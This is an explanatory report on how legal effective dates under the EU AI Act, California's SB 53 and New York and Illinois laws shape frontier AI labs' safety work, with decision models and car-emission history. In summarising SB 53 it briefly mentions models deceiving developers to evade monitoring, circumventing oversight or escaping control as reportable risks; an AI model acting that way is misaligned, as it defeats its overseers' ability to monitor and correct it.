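# How fixed regulatory effective dates shape AI labs' safety engineering roadmaps

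## What is a regulatory effective date, and which dates apply to frontier AI labs?

A regulatory effective date is the day a legal duty begins to bind the people or companies it covers. Lawmakers usually set it some time after they pass the law, so that companies can prepare and the supervising authority can hire staff and write guidance. Carmakers, airlines, banks and companies that hold personal data have long worked to such dates. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have done so since 2025.

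Frontier AI labs' first legal dates came from the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. A lab facing such a date has to decide which safety work to finish by then and what to put off to make time for it. The date may bring forward testing or security work that the lab would otherwise have done later. It may also lead to hurried work, or mainly to new documents about work the lab was doing anyway. The effect depends largely on what each law requires by its date, and these requirements differ considerably.

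### From adoption to enforcement

The EU AI Act has a separate date for each stage between the lawmakers' decision and the first possible fine. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* gives 13 June 2024 as the date of adoption, when lawmakers settled the text. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Under the original version of *Article 113* (2024), it entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August 2024. The Act became part of the law that day, but companies did not yet have to comply with any of its requirements.

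The effective date, which EU law calls the date of application, is the day a duty starts to bind, and one law can have several. The time between a rule becoming final and its effective date is the lead time. Under the current version of the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the bans on certain AI practices applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Everything else applies from 2 August 2026 by default, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows no change to the dates for general-purpose models.

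An enforcement date is the day from which an authority can investigate and fine. It can come later than the effective date, and in the EU's case even specialists had trouble working out when it was. In March 2025, Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* noted widespread reports that regulators could investigate and punish breaches from August 2025, and the Commission's own guidelines suggested the same. The law firm's paper instead concluded that these powers would start on 2 August 2026. It reasoned that this default date governed Articles 88 to 93, which give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, its powers over their providers, because those articles had no early date. Article 113 also expressly delayed the fines in Article 101. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the later date for fines, which means that labs' duties were binding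 for a year before they could be fined for breaching them.

That year ended on schedule, and on 3 August 2026 *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines. The Commission can fine a lab just for refusing a request for information.

A grace period is time after the effective date when the authority does not punish violations, either because the law does not yet allow it to or because it has promised not to. Labs in the EU had both kinds. The European Commission could not yet fine them, and it promised leniency to companies that signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. If a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year and help it comply fully.

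A legacy exemption often gives products already on sale extra time to comply with a new rule, or releases them from it altogether. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025 get no extra time. A lab places a model on the market when it first offers it in the EU, whether through a programming interface, a cloud service or a download.

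Some duties are triggered by events, such as a model release or a safety incident, rather than by a calendar date. For example, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, a certain amount of computation. This duty applies from the effective date, but when it falls due depends on the lab's training schedule. A lab that released no new model in Europe after August 2025 would have had little to do under the general-purpose rules before August 2027.

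### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU imposes two layers of duties. The first applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, who must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results ready for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law, providers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video.

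The second layer matters more for safety engineering. It covers models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes above 10^25 operations and which the Commission can also assign by decision. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55* their providers must:

- evaluate the model with protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
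- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These rules are principles-based, meaning that they state a result or a standard of care and leave the method to the company. Article 55, for example, requires "adequate" security by a certain date but does not specify any controls to install.

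The Code of Practice was meant to fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few that make the most advanced models. That chapter's central document is a Model Report, which Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as setting out how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The provider must keep the report current and must prepare it before placing the model on the market, so this deadline also depends on the release date.

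Signing the Code is voluntary. A lab that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by some other adequate means, so it has to develop and defend its own interpretation of the law. Signing can also help a lab that is later fined, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the fine.

### Safety frameworks and safety roadmaps

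Labs had set themselves a deadline before any of these laws applied. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them, by 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

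A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Under the Seoul text, a framework should set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how the lab chose them. It should also describe how the lab checks whether a model has come near a threshold, which safeguards it will apply, and what process it will follow if they fall short. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to assign responsibilities and resources inside the company and to explain what part outsiders play.

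A safety roadmap is a lab's plan of safety and security work, with the order and target date of each item. Suppose a framework requires strong protection against theft for the weights of any model above a certain capability. (Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model.) The roadmap would list which access controls to build first, which hardware to replace next, the team in charge and the month when each part should be working. Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires a lab to write a roadmap, so a legal date affects it indirectly, through the documents, tests and reports that must be ready by then.

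### What SB 53 requires

California made the voluntary framework a legal duty through SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places most of its duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

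The duties tied to calendar dates apply to large developers. From 1 January 2026, they must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The remaining deadlines depend on events. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

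The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

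The law specifies the framework's content in more detail than the Seoul text does, listing ten topics. A developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, sets and tests capability thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses third-party assessors, updates the framework, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and governs these processes internally. The tenth topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

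SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to each topic. It does not set thresholds or specify how strong safeguards must be. On 1 January 2026 a lab had to have a published framework and be following it, but it did not need to have reached any particular level of safety. A lab violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. These rules give labs a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit only to what they are sure they can do.

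### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers still had to enact. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, frontier developers must file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. The final version adopts California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead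 of $30 million.

Illinois went further than either state. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The disclosures to the state and the whistleblower duties take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the penalties match New York's, but dates the signing to 7 July.

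Congress could still override these state laws, and SB 53 itself yields to any federal law that does so. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not repeal any state law, but two drafts in Congress would override state laws. The first, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described the second, a Senate draft that pairs the override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to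 block unsafe models.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. A lab planning for the Illinois audit in 2028 has to allow for the chance that the requirement may no longer apply by then.

### The dates in one table

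The lead times below run from the governor's signature for state laws, from publication in the Official Journal for the EU, and from the announcement for the Seoul pledge.

| Date | What falls due | Lead time in days | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Seoul pledge: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | 265 | None (voluntary) |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties for general-purpose models newly placed on the market | 386 | No fines before 2 August 2026 |
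| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53: published framework; release and incident reports from then on | 94 | $1 million per violation |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: the Commission can investigate and fine | 751 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act: disclosures, risk documents, incident reports | 280 from the final text, 378 from the first signature | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
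| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315: disclosures to the state, whistleblower duties | 179 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| 2 August 2027 | EU: duties extend to models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 1,116 | As for 2 August 2026 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315: framework and yearly independent audit | 544 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's maximum fine is much larger than the American maximum for a single violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum rises with turnover, and a lab with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. American fines apply per violation, so they could add up, but for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If labs respond mainly to the size of the fine, the EU's August 2026 date should have influenced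 them more than SB 53's January 2026 date.

### Why the official lead time can mislead

According to the table, labs had 386 days to prepare for the EU duties and 94 days for SB 53. Both figures are poor estimates of the notice labs actually had, one too high and the other too low.

The EU AI Act, published in the Official Journal in July 2024, would require labs to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods and secure them adequately. The Code of Practice was meant to set out what the AI Office would accept as sufficient. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reported. Labs then had 23 days before the obligations applied on 2 August, and the Commission's guidelines on key concepts were still to come, according to National Law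 Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office invited companies to sign on 17 July, with a public list of signatories to follow on 1 August, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Formal confirmation that following the Code would be an adequate way to show compliance came only on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), so a lab that waited for that assurance before committing engineers had one day left before the obligations applied.

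Few labs can have started from nothing, however. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three earlier drafts, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, so a lab willing to work from a changing text could have begun some eight months before the final Code. Fines could not begin until August 2026, 388 days after the final Code was published. A lab's lead time therefore depended on whether it aimed to comply from the first day or only in time to avoid fines.

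California's 94 days were short by comparison, but the core duty of publishing a framework was already familiar. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The Seoul signatories had also promised to publish frameworks by a date nearly eleven months before SB 53 took effect. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Those labs could use the 94 days mostly to adapt an existing document and set up the new reporting channels, while a developer without a framework also had to write one.

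New York's lead time is harder to measure. Labs could plan around 1 January 2027 from December 2025, when Davis Wright Tremaine expected that date, but the definition of a large developer and the size of the penalties changed in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. If the office uses that power late, labs in New York could face the same problem they had in Europe in July 2025, when they had known the date for a year but the instructions were only a few weeks old.

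## Why would a fixed date change when a firm does its safety work?

Safety work competes with product work for the same engineers, and without a deadline it is easy to put off. With a legal date, a manager can work backwards to a start date. If a law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the safety work needs twenty weeks, that work has to start by mid-August 2026, and the manager can reserve the engineers before they start on other projects.

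A fixed date also binds competitors at the same time, which matters when a company fears losing ground to a rival during the weeks it spends on safety. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The company has since taken a similar position on slowing down AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

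In an older example from the American car industry, Congress told carmakers in 1975 to roughly double the average fuel economy of their new cars, with targets for particular model years. Fuel economy rose by over 60% in ten years and stayed high after gasoline prices fell, according to Glazer and Lave's *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not* (1994). Part of their explanation is that a manager who makes an unusual investment alone is blamed if it fails, but usually isn't if every other firm fails the same way. A rule that makes the whole industry invest therefore lowers the risk to the manager's career. Economists dispute how much the rule contributed. Some credit oil prices, while one estimate that Glazer and Lave cite finds that the standards had at least twice the effect of prices.

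Finally, a fixed date lets outsiders see which firms are late. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) named Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply. Journalists can rank companies this way only when they all face the same date. They can also rank only what they can see, so the pressure to be on time is stronger for a published document than for access controls inside a data center.

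### The value of waiting

The same date can be a reason to delay the work. Glazer and Lave list three conditions under which it pays to delay an investment, even one that looks profitable today: the firm cannot recover the money later, it is unsure about the future and learns more only gradually, and it can still invest later.

In one example, a project costs 100 now and returns either 80 or 140 in the next period, with equal probability. Investing immediately gives an expected profit of 10. A firm that waits until it knows the return will skip the project if the return is 80 and make 40 if it is 140, so its expected profit is 20, twice as much as from investing immediately.

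Much of a firm's uncertainty when preparing for a new law is about the law itself. Lawmakers may postpone the date, rewrite the requirement or override it with another law, which could make early work unnecessary or leave it in the wrong form.

### A decision rule

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *q* be the chance that the date moves. Let *K* be the extra cost of having waited if the date holds, which consists of the cost of rushing plus expected penalties. Let *W* be the cost saved by having waited if the date moves. Waiting then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*K* and an expected saving of *qW*. Starting early pays when

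(1 − *q*)*K* > *qW*, that is, when *q* < *K*/(*K* + *W*).

Suppose that *K* is $6 million and *W* is $4 million. The threshold is 6/10, so the firm should start early if it thinks the chance of a change is below 60%. At a 30% chance, waiting costs an expected $4.2 million and saves an expected $1.2 million. If *W* is $9 million, because more of the early work would be useless under a changed rule, the threshold falls to 6/15, or 40%. A firm that sees a 50% chance of a change should therefore start early if *W* is $4 million but wait if it is $9 million.

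Firms that face the same date can also disagree about *q*. After Congress tightened car emission limits in 1970, General Motors and Ford invested heavily in pollution controls. Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law, according to a summary of Gerard and Lave's 2005 research quoted in *Regulator credibility*.

### What the penalties add

Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53's fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and that a missing document or an unreported incident is enough to bring one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

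The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the financial year before the fine, so a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That alone would put the maximum at about $1 billion, about a thousand times the maximum penalty under SB 53. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the maximum will be about $1.5 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 alongside the jump in revenue. For a company growing this fast, the possible fine increases the longer the Commission takes over a case.

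However, the penalty counts toward *K* only at its expected value, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table below assumes that rushing costs $5 million and adds three different penalties. The costs and probabilities are illustrative, except for SB 53's maximum penalty and the rough size of the EU's.

| Expected penalty for missing the date | *K* | Threshold if *W* is $4 million | Threshold if *W* is $9 million |
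|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | 56% | 36% |
| One maximum SB 53 penalty, certain to follow | $6 million | 60% | 40% |
| A 1% chance of a $1 billion EU fine | $15 million | 79% | 63% |

An SB 53 penalty would barely change when a firm does its safety work, even if the firm were certain to be fined, whereas a small chance of a large EU fine would change it a lot. So if California's effective date made labs start earlier, the SB 53 fine is unlikely to be the main reason.

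California considered much larger penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $200 million to train, those caps would have been $20 million and $60 million.

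### Costs other than fines

Some firms treat a fine as a price they can pay instead of complying. Under the American fuel economy law, carmakers owed $5 per car for every 0.1 miles per gallon they fell short of the standard. In 1991, BMW paid about $14.9 million and Mercedes-Benz about $17.6 million. Glazer and Lave note that no American carmaker paid a fine in any year, although credits for beating the standard in other years helped them avoid fines.

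Loss of market access is harder to treat this way. The European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, and a provider that fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 of the AI Act also risks a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, losing a market that brings in a tenth of its sales would cost about $570 million a month, so two months would cost more than a $1 billion fine. Governments do use such powers against frontier labs. Anthropic, for example, has reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Although an export control is not a penalty for missing a compliance date, it shows how quickly a government order can put a lab's main product at risk.

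Missing a date can also lead to lawsuits and damage a company's reputation. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns of a loss of goodwill among people who use AI, and notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue employers that retaliate against them. A company that punishes an employee for objecting to a missed duty could therefore be sued. These costs are difficult to estimate and depend on somebody outside the company finding out about the missed date, but for SB 53 they probably make up more of *K* than the fine does.

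### When firms can move the date themselves

The decision rule assumes the firm can only estimate *q*, but a firm with influence over the regulator can also try to raise it. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments gave carmakers a chance to do this by letting the head of the Environmental Protection Agency suspend the emission standards for a year if the companies could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how, from 1972 to 1975, the agency assessed the technology and held hearings on whether to suspend the standards.

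When a regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, a company can gain by making little progress, because its failure becomes evidence that the target is too hard. Yao (1988) analyzed this problem with game theory in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarizes Yao's result: an industry that chooses its investment jointly will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit in advance and does not know what the industry could achieve.

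*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) models how far such a firm would fall short. The firm can improve its product before the government confirms the standard, or make up the difference afterwards, usually at greater cost. A regulatory bureau always wants to enforce the standard. The government's chief executive would relax it if enforcement had become too costly for society, but the firm does not know whether he can overrule the bureau. In the model, the firm either meets the standard or misses it by a lot. A small shortfall gains the firm nothing, because even an executive who could relax the standard would enforce it.

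The firm complies only if it thinks the probability that the executive has that power is below a cut-off. The cut-off is 54.5% when late work costs the same as early work, and 42.6% when late work costs six times as much. The simple rule that a higher cost of rushing always encourages an early start therefore needs correcting. In Kleit's model, a higher cost also makes the government more reluctant to insist on a rush, and over this range that effect is stronger. A government that cares less about the future, perhaps because an election is near, is also less credible. Reducing the weight it gives to the next period by a fifth lowers the cut-off from 54.5% to 48.4%.

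Competition can reverse the incentive to hold back research. Puller compared a monopolist with two competing firms, each under a regulator who could commit to a standard and under one who could adjust it after seeing what the firms had developed. The monopolist facing an adjustable standard did no research, and the regulator settled for a 77% cut in pollution per unit, against 90% with commitment. With two firms, the cuts were 97% and 98%. Neither firm could safely hold back, because its rival might develop the technology, persuade the regulator to tighten the standard and leave it with higher costs.

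The oil company Unocal, for example, applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990. Six months later, it presented research to California's air regulator showing that such fuel was fairly cheap to make. The regulator, unaware of the patent, adopted standards that overlapped with it. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

The incentive disappears if competitors can copy the work. In Puller's two-firm example, research fell to zero once 80% of each firm's technology spilled over to the other. Puller warns that the results depend on the particular cost and demand functions, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a real industry will behave.

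### Time pressure in software projects

The other main part of *K* is the harm done by rushing. Much of the safety work at frontier labs is software work, and *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, found that most of the high-quality studies report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Most models for estimating project costs instead assume that a compressed schedule needs more hours in total. A manager who looks only at hours may therefore conclude that rushing did little harm.

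Studies most often detect the effect during quality assurance, when a team looks for defects. This is worrying for safety work because testing a model for dangerous behavior is also a search for defects, and when a search finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether it was careful or hurried. The effect also depends on what developers already know, and tight deadlines do more damage to algorithmic tasks.

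An earlier review, *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), suggests that softer deadlines, which let a team move a feature to the next release, may reduce or remove the harm from time pressure. It also suggests that overdue projects are lower in quality and need more rework, and leaves both hypotheses for others to test. SB 53's date is soft in this sense, because a lab can wait to add a commitment to its framework until the work behind it is ready.

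### How well the assumptions fit frontier labs

The rule fits best where early work is useful only for complying with the law. For a system that files disclosures with a single state, for example, *W* is close to the full cost of building it. Protecting model weights from theft is useful whether or not a date moves, so *W* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. A lab following the rule would start its security work early and wait to write documents specific to one law until that law's text was final.

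Money is a poor measure of *K* or *W* for a lab as rich as Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's account has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Experienced safety staff and computing power are probably scarcer, so a lab might do better to count *K* and *W* in weeks of specialists' time. The same safety work may also take less of that time later. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and a lab that expects its models to take over more engineering has a reason to wait even if it is certain that the date will hold.

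Strategic delay fits AI labs less well. Carmakers could tell a regulator that the technology did not exist, but a lab can hardly claim that publishing a safety framework is impossible when its competitors have done so. The EU's requirement to evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods comes closer to Puller's case, because a lab that invents a better test may raise the standard that the Commission expects of every lab, including the inventor. Whether that discourages the work depends on how easily others can copy it. Other labs can quickly adopt a published test method, but they need longer to acquire the staff and computing power to run it well.

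Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The company said the law would formalize practices that it and many other labs already followed, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a lab that had none. Its support is equally consistent with wanting to raise rivals' costs and with sincerely wanting common rules.

The rule also leaves out some of a lab's choices, such as starting part of the work early or pretending to have done it. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2026) models carmakers that decide how much to invest in compliant technology, learn whether it works, and then decide whether to cheat. If a duty falls due when a model is released, a lab that is running late can also postpone the release, which loses sales but gives its engineers more time.

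## How much lead time have firms needed, and when did they start?

Firms have tended to start only when the slowest part of the work required it, however much notice they had. American carmakers had less than four years to cut exhaust emissions by 90%, and they began research almost immediately because preparing a factory alone took two years. Aircraft owners had almost ten years to install a transmitter, and most of those who met the deadline installed it in the last three years or so. Large companies had about two years before their first audits of internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and those audits cost much more than the regulator had projected.

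### Car emissions: a limit that almost no car could meet

On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the percentages into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. It set the test procedure at the same time, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1973 ruling on the standards, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*.

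The first 1975 models would go on sale in late summer 1974, and factories needed about two years to tool up for a new model. Tooling therefore had to start about 20 months after the law passed and 14 months after the test procedure was final. Engineers could keep improving the design while the factories tooled up, so they did not have to finish the research before tooling began.

Carmakers fought the law but also started work on emission controls. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, 2007). Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early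 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. Patenting by both carmakers and their suppliers rose with the cost of compliance in the early 1970s and again in the early 1990s, after Congress had tightened the standards a second time, but not in between. Patents are a rough measure of research, since some inventions are never patented and many patents are worth little, but the timing suggests that firms did not wait to see whether the deadline would be postponed.

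In March and April 1972, five companies asked for the one-year suspension the law allowed. The EPA had results from 500 test cars. Only one met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles the controls had to last. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, nevertheless refused the requests in May, after adjusting the test results to predict what the companies could achieve by 1975.

On 10 February 1973 the court sent that decision back to him. It agreed that he could count on technology still in development, but he had to show that his method of prediction was reliable. He had assumed, for example, that emissions from Ford's cars would fall between 4,000 and 50,000 miles, whereas the National Academy of Sciences multiplied them by 2.5.

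The judges also weighed the two possible mistakes. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrongful refusal to suspend the standard by relaxing it later, but could not undo a wrongful suspension. The D.C. Circuit thought that a late relaxation would punish whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cars with the new controls drove less well. If a competitor failed in 1974 and the EPA relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter standard and would be selling worse cars. A one-year delay, by contrast, would do fairly little damage to the air.

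Ruckelshaus held new hearings and decided again on 11 April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his reasoning, including an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the minimum share of each company's sales that could pass the 1975 test.

| Company | Share of sales able to pass the 1975 test |
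|---|---|
| General Motors | 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | None |
| Whole industry | 66% |

All these companies had the same notice. Chrysler, which may have doubted that the government would enforce the law, spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford and General Motors in each of the three years after the law passed. Per dollar of sales, it spent about a third as much. Ruckelshaus called this troubling but said smaller carmakers might be less able to pay for research, since American Motors had spent about as much as Chrysler relative to its market share.

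The technology had improved considerably in the eleven months since Ruckelshaus's first decision. Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles, and at the end three met the limits and two came close. The main device was the catalytic converter, which burns off pollutants in the exhaust, and the remaining problem was to make ten million of them in the first year. To meet the date, companies had committed money to plants and tools while the design was still changing. They usually tried a new part on some models first, but had dropped that step, and they had cut the time for correcting faults on new assembly lines. General Motors testified that serious production problems were "very probable". Ruckelshaus took such warnings seriously because two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar evidence even though a delay would cost them sales. He said he might have discounted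 the warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who wanted a delay.

The EPA administrator suspended the 1975 car emission limits for a year and set interim ones. Most models could meet the national interim limits, 15 grams of carbon monoxide and 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, without a catalytic converter. Cars for California, about a tenth of national sales, faced stricter limits that required one. Every manufacturer would therefore have to learn to build cars with converters, but a fault in the converters would not stop production nationwide.

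Converters spread much faster than the interim limits required. According to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), 85% of 1975 cars had one. Part of the reason was the oil embargo that began in late 1973. Carmakers could meet the interim limits without converters, but the cars would have used more fuel. They had also already paid for much of the plant, so the original date probably influenced the 1975 models even after Ruckelshaus had suspended it.

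The EPA expected emission controls to cost about $160 more on a 1975 car than on a 1973 car, with the converter accounting for about $57 of the increase. Chen and colleagues cite a later EPA comparison in which the agency's forecasts of emission-control costs were within 20% of the actual figures, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high.

The interim limits were about 83% below the emissions of a car with no controls, so most of the improvement arrived on the original date. But cars did not have to meet the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 or the original carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and the EPA waived the carbon monoxide limit for about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit before it took effect in 1981. Manufacturers introduced the three-way catalyst, which treats all three pollutants, in that year's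 models, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

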